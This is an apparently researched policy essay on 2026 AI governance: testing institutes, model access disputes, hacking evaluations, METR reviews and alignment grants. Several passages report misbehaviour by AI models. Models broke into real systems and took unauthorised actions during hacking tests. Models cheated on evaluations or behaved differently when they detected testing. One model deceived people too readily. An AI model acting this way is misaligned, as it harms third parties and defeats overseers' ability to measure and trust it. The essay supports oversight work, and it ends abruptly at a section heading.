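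Restriction can still do a lot of harm. If advanced AI would save five million lives a year through better medicine, a pause that delays this by ten years would result in 50 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 points. Counting future generations would make the case for the pause stronger.

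That calculation supports Grace only if the pause lowers the risk. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower it, since authoritarian states would almost certainly carry on. They add that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so a delay could lead to a catastrophe. These are good objections to one country stopping alone, but they are weaker against a treaty that everybody obeys.

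### What each camp would accept

Supporters of permissionless innovation accept voluntary standards and the enforcement of existing law. Thierer would also let Congress pass national rules, and mentions the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual deepfakes, which the House had just approved 409 to 2. Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the new Congress as a chance for light federal legislation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

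Scher and colleagues want governments to start doing much more than that now. Their list includes hiring experts, funding research on evaluations, creating a federal team to assess models, and having companies share important developments with officials in confidence. They also want governments to start tracking AI chips and developing ways to verify how people use them. They expect agreement to come in stages, beginning with joint declarations and limited information sharing between the United States and China.

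Thierer's testimony doesn't discuss testing institutes, research grants or chip tracking, so those entries in the table follow from his general principles.

| Measure | Permissionless innovation | Binding limits first |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary technical standards | Supports | Supports as preparation |
| Government testing institute | Could accept if testing is voluntary | Supports as preparation |
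| Safety research grants | Could accept | Supports as preparation |
| Broad reporting duties | Opposes | Supports as preparation |
| Tracking of AI chips | Would probably oppose | Supports as preparation |
| Approval before development | Opposes | Considers essential |

Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier development would be a bad idea and would have no realistic chance of being adopted soon. But they argue that supporters of a ban should back early measures in the meantime, and MIRI's list suggests that many already do. Both camps could therefore accept a voluntary testing institute and research grants, although they would disagree about what should follow.

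### Three factual questions

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on evidence about three questions:

1. Can a testing body do its job without legal power? If it can, libertarians have a good case for keeping tests voluntary. If companies can withhold the models that matter most, a government will have to choose between compulsion and ignorance.
2. Do testing and research grants make a disaster less likely? If they lead companies to fix dangerous models or change their plans, they are valuable even without a treaty. If they only produce reports, the fear of false reassurance becomes more serious.
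3. Do steps that one country or company takes alone lead to wider agreement? If others copy them, even a costly measure can be worth starting alone. If rivals use the opportunity to get ahead, governments should prefer measures that pay off at home and make any costly limits conditional on others joining.

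## Whether a testing body can work without legal power or political independence

AISI worked for almost three years without any legal right to see a model, because the leading companies chose to show it theirs. Then, in September 2026, the White House asked two of those companies to withhold new models. CAISSI has had a different problem in 2026, losing two directors and going silent. The two cases need different remedies, since a legal right to see models would not stop a government from silencing the people who test them.

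### How AISI lost its access and got it back

The US government was already controlling who could use new American models. In June it used existing law to cut off one model because of security flaws, according to a speaker in a House of Lords debate quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. By July it was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). The restrictions reached AISI in September:

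- Before 24 September: Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos 5.1, to a set of American organisations but not to AISI. This was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.
- 24 September: Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, as Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, recounts.
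- 25 September: a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg.
- 11 October: The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

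The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption was probably longer. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment on the reversal when Reuters asked them, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

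A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make its own systems secure before sharing the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, but keeping the model from AISI may not have made theft much less likely. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies themselves couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

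Even a rule that the US reviews models first can leave AISI no time to test before release. If a company offers a model three weeks before release and the American review takes two, AISI has one week for work that might need three. If the American review takes all three weeks, AISI can't start until the model is public.

The White House made a request, not an order. But the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg. A company with that experience would have good reason to comply.

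### What AISI could do in the meantime

AISI could still test open-weight models and anything that companies sold to the public in Britain, and it could continue its research and improve its tests. American car safety officials work in much the same way. They buy cars from dealers, drive them into walls and publish the results without needing the manufacturers' consent. But carmakers sell the same car to everybody, and AISI couldn't buy Mythos 5.1.

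A short gap does limited damage to AISI's general knowledge. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) said that, by AISI's measurements, the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows by about 8 per cent in 17 days but more than doubles in six months. The newest models were well ahead of the trend, so AISI would fall behind faster than that. The greater harm from a short gap is that AISI loses the chance to warn a developer about a particular model before customers start using it.

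AISI had a security problem of its own over the summer. In a test for which it had deliberately switched on internet access, AI agents took actions its staff hadn't intended. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published what it found. It now limits internet access more tightly and monitors its tests in real time. The White House gave a different reason for its request, but a company that didn't want to share a model could easily cite this incident. If Parliament gives AISI a right to see models, it should also require AISI to keep them secure.

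### The directors' letter

On 29 November AISI's two directors told the Prime Minister that companies were speeding up AI development by using AI to build their next models (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors weren't sure how far this would go, but they thought AI might improve too quickly for people to keep it under control, which could do serious harm.

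*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes extracts from the four-page letter. In them, the directors wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that they saw no reliable evidence that current methods would keep more capable systems safe. Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs the next day, and the government published the whole letter that afternoon.

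So a body with no legal powers can get a serious warning to the head of government and have it published within a day, but it has to rely on what companies choose to tell it. The evidence that AI is taking over AI research includes two company figures. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. AISI has no legal right to inspect the records behind either figure.

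The letter is weaker evidence that AISI is politically independent. Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and the warning helped him make his case. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked AISI to publish it. AISI would show its independence more clearly if it published a letter warning that a company the government was courting had released a dangerous model, or that the government's own AI policy was failing. AISI's report on its own incident is more reassuring, because it was embarrassing.

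AISI is also moving closer to ministers. In September its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce gains expert advice, but one of AISI's leaders may now help make policies that AISI's findings later call into question.

AISI has given Members of Parliament less attention. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, one committee studying AI and the future of work complained that AISI had left the committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away.

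### What the British government plans to legislate

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie quotes the promise and urges Burnham to keep it. More than two years after the election, AISI still has no power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in November that giving it that power would take legislation.

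After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 4 September 2026). Narayan's written statement three days later discussed cybersecurity guidance and a new incident response team, but announced no new powers over developers.

Narayan (2026) went a little further in his next speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, given in October, the day after the Telegraph's report. He promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary", and compared AISI's scientists to Britain's wartime codebreakers. He opened the speech with the factory inspectors of 1833. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little, he said, because the state lacked the means to enforce them. The new inspectorate had only four inspectors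 for thousands of mills.

The comparison supports hiring experts, but AISI lacks the legal power those four inspectors had. The Factory Act of 1833 gave them the right to enter any mill while it was working, and a mill owner couldn't turn them away even if a foreign government asked him to.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the main bill now before Parliament, would tighten the rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties are useful, but they fall on organisations that criminals might attack with AI, and they would not require a developer to show AISI a new model.

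On 30 November Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. He added that people in the leading companies had told him intervention was needed (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). For now he is asking developers to cooperate and offering them AISI's help. His office's statement that day did not mention a law on access to models.

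### CAISSI moves towards the White House

Most frontier developers are American and want to stay on good terms with the US government, so CAISI doesn't have AISI's problem with foreign companies. It is part of the administration's system for testing new models before deployment. But the officials above it can change its leaders, its reporting lines and what it publishes without a new law.

The changes began in April. Around the time the centre lost the first of its two directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run it. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

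In August Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports these details, citing The Information. In early November, two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story published by ABC News, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

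This puts Cairncross in an awkward position. His office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make AISI wait for an American review, and he would oversee some of the people who help carry out such reviews. If those reviews were slow, or their results were inconvenient, the public would have no report from either country.

Critics fear that officials will change or soften CAISSI's findings for political reasons or to please the AI industry, though there is no public proof that they have. The White House officials were invited to help run the centre months before Congress noticed its silence, so it is fair to ask whether they had anything to do with it. If the centre published its reports on a regular schedule, it could answer that question by releasing the next one.

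Others think being closer to President Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. This is the better of the two arguments. If a test shows that a model can shut down a power grid, somebody who works near the President can probably get the release delayed within days, while a small division of a large department might take that long to find the right person to call. Burnham's quick response to AISI's letter shows the same advantage.

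The hope for more money is less convincing, because Congress sets the centre's budget and has so far given it an eighth of what AISI gets. In any case, CAISI could have the influence and still publish its findings. Its staff could brief the White House first and publish a version without the dangerous details a few weeks later.

### Legal powers in Brussels

The European AI Office has the legal power that AISI lacks. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can require access through a technical connection and ask for source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of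 $30 billion, that is up to $900 million.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, only four months before the start of December. The office does not appear to have forced any company to hand over a frontier model yet, though a demand for documents could easily stay confidential. The Act also lets officials start with a discussion before they demand access, and a company that expects a fine may cooperate at that stage, before officials formally use their powers.

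Staff may be the tighter limit. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 people, but they included lawyers, policy officials and people who promote AI in European industry. Only one of the office's original five units was for AI safety. If the staff were spread evenly, about 25 would work on safety, compared with AISI's 100 or more technical experts. The Commission has offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with testing and related work. Contractors can add expertise quickly, but the office's own staff still have to judge the quality of their work.

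The office isn't politically independent either. It is part of a Commission department, and the Act gives the office's powers to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The Commission might hesitate to order an evaluation of an American model during a tariff dispute, even if the office's engineers recommend one.

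The Act also has a gap, because it covers only models that companies put on the European market. It probably does not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to American organisations, until the company offers it in Europe.

### Which protections a country can adopt alone

| Protection | What it could have prevented in 2026 | Can one country adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A law that establishes the body | The plan to move CAISSI's senior staff without a vote | Yes |
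| A fixed term for the director | A dismissal within days | Yes in Britain; difficult in the US |
| A duty to publish | CAISSI's unexplained silence | Yes |
| A budget that ministers don't control | Nothing so far, but it would make threats to cut funding less effective | Yes |
| A legal right to see models | The withholding of models from AISI | Only partly, unless the country is the US |

Britain's National Audit Office, which audits government spending, already has all five protections. Its head serves a single ten-year term and can be dismissed only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. A parliamentary commission, rather than the Treasury, examines its budget. Its auditors have a legal right to see the documents they need, and they publish their reports. Parliament could give AISI the first four protections without international agreement.

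Civil servants would lose some control over AISI and might find it harder to get quick, confidential advice from it. A duty to publish would also need an exception for details that could help attackers. To stop officials from using that exception to withhold everything, the law could require the director to publish at least the name of each model tested, the date, and whether anyone had removed material from the report.

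A fixed term is harder to secure in the US. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't protect the single head of the federal consumer finance agency from dismissal by the President, and it would probably rule the same way on a director of CAISI. Congress could instead put a testing body under its own control, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves for 15 years. That office mainly investigates and reports, as a testing body does.

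A country without frontier companies has the least control over access to models. Britain could make access a condition of sale. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year there, releases a new model every six months, and has to give AISI three weeks with each one before selling it in Britain. Even if the developer earned nothing in Britain during those six weeks each year, it would lose about $115 million. In practice it would lose much less, because customers would keep using the old model. Most companies would accept that loss to keep the other $885 million.

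But if the White House forbids the company to share the model, the company can't obey both governments. It will probably sell the model in Britain late or not at all, and AISI still won't see it. British businesses would then lack a tool that their American competitors were using. The EU can demand more because its market is several times larger, but it would face the same difficulty. A condition of sale also does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download.

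The US can solve this alone. An act of Congress could require frontier developers to show new models to CAISI and allow them to share the models with named allied institutes at the same time, under agreed security rules. Until then, AISI's best protection is to be useful enough that companies and American officials want its results. That was enough, with a minister's help, for AISI to regain its access in October, but it may not be enough when its findings are unwelcome.

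## Whether testing and grants reduce the risk

AISI regained its early access to American models in October. But a test reduces the risk only if it measures the danger correctly, the people in charge believe the result, and one of them does something different because of it.

If a model has a serious flaw and each of these steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the developer fixes the flaw 73 per cent of the time. If the chance that anyone acts is only 20 per cent, that falls to 16 per cent, and a perfect test would raise it only to 18 per cent. Doubling the chance of action to 40 per cent would raise it to 32 per cent. A government that already has good tests and credible testers should therefore put more effort into getting companies to respond.

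### AISI's hardest hacking test

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built several harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models have broken into the hardest of them.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps and planted no weaknesses for models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The models had to take control of the research part of the network without human help. The figures below come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s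 hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra may sometimes fail, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still succeed in all 12 trials about 5 per cent of the time. But an attacker can try again for $168, so the model doesn't have to succeed every time.

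At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs come to about $2,000. Building the network cost far more, since five specialists working for five months would cost about $520,000 at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI can still use the network to see when weaker models catch up, but it can now compare the strongest models only by how quickly and cheaply they finish.

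### What the test measured

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

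All of this made the task easier than it should have been. But real companies have careless users and years of old software, which Zero Energy lacked. AISI also thinks a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could have improved the results.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, is more reassuring about one of the same models. Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both results can be right, because the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A minister who had seen only one result would have judged the danger differently depending on which one it was.

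Some problems affect hacking tests in general. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. It has also shown that letting models use more computing during a test changes how capable they appear and how fast frontier capabilities seem to be advancing. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### What followed from the result

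Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its own tests couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched that model in mid-November. AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, just before the launch, and its results support the rating. There is no public sign that AISI's results changed the release date or the safeguards.

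They did give outsiders a better reason to believe OpenAI, since a company's own claim that its model is dangerously capable can look like advertising. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences now.

How long those organisations have to repair their systems depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. An earlier AISI comparison found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available for anyone to download between March and June 2027, and users could remove its safeguards. AISI warned that the comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Even so, a hospital that starts repairs in December probably has a few months' head start, though the test doesn't help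 hospitals that ignore the NCSC.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

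They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So their agreement offers little reassurance about future models. If a model is considered safe because it can't do much harm, that argument won't cover a more capable successor.

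METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, this time from AI that automates research, but thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks after that date, and such a delay makes an early warning less useful.

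METR had reviewed the same subject in Anthropic's February report. An important part of Anthropic's case that the risk was very low was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and imprecise to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

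METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. According to METR, by 3 March Anthropic had also sent a revised version of a separate report on sabotage dated 11 February. The reviews seem to have improved Anthropic's reports fairly quickly. There is less evidence that they changed what Anthropic did with its models, and the February report covered a model that was already public.

Anthropic can accept a reviewer's criticism and carry on. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that the latest version of the company's safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) recounts Amodei's reply that the change was necessary for flexibility. Under the new policy, a finding of inadequate evidence doesn't oblige the company to do anything in particular, though that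 flexibility may well be sensible when rivals won't stop.

### When companies have acted

Companies respond most readily when a tester demonstrates a specific flaw. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. Combined, they could have let a skilled attacker take over a customer's session, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. In September OpenAI said it had fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured some of its safeguards after British and American government testers found a general way around them.

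Outside testers have also influenced which version of a model a company releases. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived people too readily, and advised Anthropic not to release it or use it internally. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Its own staff had noticed related problems in the early version, so it might have done this without Apollo's advice.

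An outside review can uncover problems while a company is still preparing for it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, staff collecting material for METR's investigation came across records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic might not have found this case without the investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

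Repeated testing also gives developers earlier results to improve on. OpenAI has internal and outside testers look for ways around its safeguards, and checks new models against the methods they found earlier. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests on its set of such tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. That is a big improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

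Clear cases of an outside test delaying a frontier model are hard to find, perhaps partly because companies seldom explain why they changed a release date. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training in 2026 after a series of real incidents. By then the models had already affected people outside the companies.

### What testing misses, and what it can cause

A safeguard that does well in a test may not always be on. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. These filters did not run on its contractors' chats with the models between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A tester who attacked the filters during those eleven months could have concluded that they worked very well. Supporters of binding limits worry about this kind of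 false reassurance, and the episode supports Apollo's case for examining a company's procedures as well as its models.

Tests can also cause harm. In 9 of 43 runs in AISI's summer incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the four earlier cases, the people running the tests had connected the models to the internet by mistake. This damage counts against the benefits of hacking tests, and part of a testing budget has to pay for secure equipment.

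AISI has since looked for similar behaviour in other models. In September it reported a new evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This warning is useful, but a developer still has to change the model.

Cotra thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence about such behaviour and publish as much of it as they can. Companies would then learn from each other's methods, and independent scientists could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. Publication would make a result easier to believe, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on it.

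### What alignment research has achieved

Research grants take more steps than tests to make a model safer. A researcher has to discover something useful, a developer has to adopt it, and it has to keep working as models change. Recent work at Anthropic gives some evidence on the last requirement.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to give people good advice on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though advising someone else is a different task from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

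This suggests that alignment training can carry over to new situations if it teaches the reasons for good behaviour. But Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work inside, concludes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, because a method can pass several tests and still fail in situations nobody thought to test. A funder should therefore ask for results on audits that the researchers didn't design and didn't train the model to pass.

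Developers can also report progress on safety when they have only built a more capable model, because safety scores can rise with general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined models' scores on standard tests of ability into one measure of general capability, and checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including a popular test of truthfulness. Some others, such as tests of bias and of flattering the user, did not rise in the same way.

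Suppose a new training method raises a safety score from 60 to 75, but an equally capable model trained without it scores 72. Only 3 of the 15 points should be credited to the method. The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, but comparing against an equally capable model is still a sensible condition for a grant.

### What would show that public money made a difference

Anthropic paid for both of its studies itself, which shows that a company will fund some research into whether its own methods work. Public money needs to fund research that companies would not. The study by Baines and colleagues, which the Alignment Project supported, is a good candidate. It found that a small change to the training examples undid most of the benefit of training on principles. Another is AISI's own work on open-weight protein models. AISI reported in October that removing dangerous material from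 these models' training data is an effective safeguard, but that further training may undo it. A company that gives such models away has little commercial reason to pay for that research.

Still, another funder might have paid for either study, as seems to happen with some ordinary science grants. Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011) compared scientists who narrowly won grants from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed out. A typical grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, apparently because many unsuccessful applicants found other money. Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) found a much larger effect for small companies, whose chance of later getting venture capital roughly doubled with an early grant from the US Department of Energy. Public money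 for alignment may likewise make the most difference to newcomers with few other funders.

The Alignment Project could make a similar comparison by checking how many of the 41 shortlisted proposals it didn't fund went ahead anyway with money from a company or foundation. If 30 per cent did, and the funded projects would have found other money at the same rate, about £19 million of the £27 million paid for additional research. The other £8 million replaced money that somebody else would have spent.

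The funded projects were probably better than the rejected ones, though, and might have found other money more easily. A fairer comparison would use only proposals reviewers scored just above and just below the cut-off. Better still, AISI could choose by lottery among proposals reviewers consider equally good, as the British Academy has done for its small research grants since 2022. With only a few dozen projects, the results would be rough, but they would improve if other funders did the same.

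Additional research reduces the risk only if somebody uses it. After two or three years, a funder could check whether developers had adopted a method, estimate when they would have found it on their own, and check whether separate audits showed more improvement than greater capability would explain. If a study found a fault in an existing method, the funder could check whether developers had repaired or abandoned that method.

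The first Alignment Project grants are only ten months old, so it is too early to evaluate most of their effects. But AISI could now ask the 41 unsuccessful shortlisted applicants whether they found other funding.

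## Whether steps taken alone lead to wider agreement

A costly measure, such as strict domestic safety rules, is worth taking alone only if there is a reasonable chance that other countries will follow. Governments have quickly copied each other's testing institutes, but hardly any have limited what companies may build. The best evidence on whether such limits spread therefore comes from other fields.

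### How national institutes became a network

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and the United States announced its own institute the same month. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes. The network launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It launched one year after Britain founded AISI, while ISO usually takes three years to develop a single standard.

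The members soon began testing models together. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, on AI agents. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The old name had included "Safety", a word that AISI and its American counterpart had already dropped from their own names. The change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. In February 2026, the American centre said it would "advocate for U.S. interests"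 in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

### What the first guidance settles

The network completed its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests in which software, often another language model, marks a model's answers. It is for outside evaluators and builds on NIST's draft practices for benchmark evaluations.

One recommendation is to use one set of questions for adjusting a test and another for the final result. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a tester tries ten ways of wording the instructions, none better than the others. The best of the ten will score about 58 per cent on average by luck, so reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about eight points.

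NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for adjustments, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With 100 questions, this leaves at most 30 for the final score, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 6 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more.

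The members also agree that testers should:

- decide what they want to measure before they start
- have people check a sample of the automatic marks
- keep full records and report how uncertain the result is
- state whether the model's safeguards were on
- look for cheating, and report any sign that the model knew it was taking a test

The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover AI agents in detail, attacks on safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, or experiments with volunteers, so it offers little help with AISI's Zero Energy test or Apollo's work on deception. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every recommendation and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

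The members also haven't settled some questions within its scope, including which steps a tester with little money should prioritise and how to measure whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. On the first question, France's institute recommends working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to work on agents next.

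The guidance is voluntary: it sets out what evaluators "should" do and has no means of enforcement. Governments in the network don't have to write it into laws or contracts. Membership also didn't stop the White House from asking American companies in September to keep new models from AISI.

### China's place outside the network

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the network has excluded China from the start. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the safety institutes. It brings together existing universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, so it isn't a close match for AISI. Still, China wanted something similar within 15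 months of AISI's founding, even though it was outside the network.

Experts from the two sides do meet. In July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion of testing and standards in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Andrew Yao argued there for open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests. CnAISDA experts also met the Safe AI Forum in March, according to I-AIIG (2026).

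The United States and China agreed on new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a reason to talk even without much trust. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

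Later that month the two governments made this a regular dialogue. But the White House didn't define what would count as an incident for the new alert channel, as Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Public statements also don't explain who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

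Testing may become part of the dialogue between the US and China. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing models before release. National institutes have helped to make this exchange possible, since governments with no testers would have little to share. But nine days later, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

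### Seismology before the nuclear test ban

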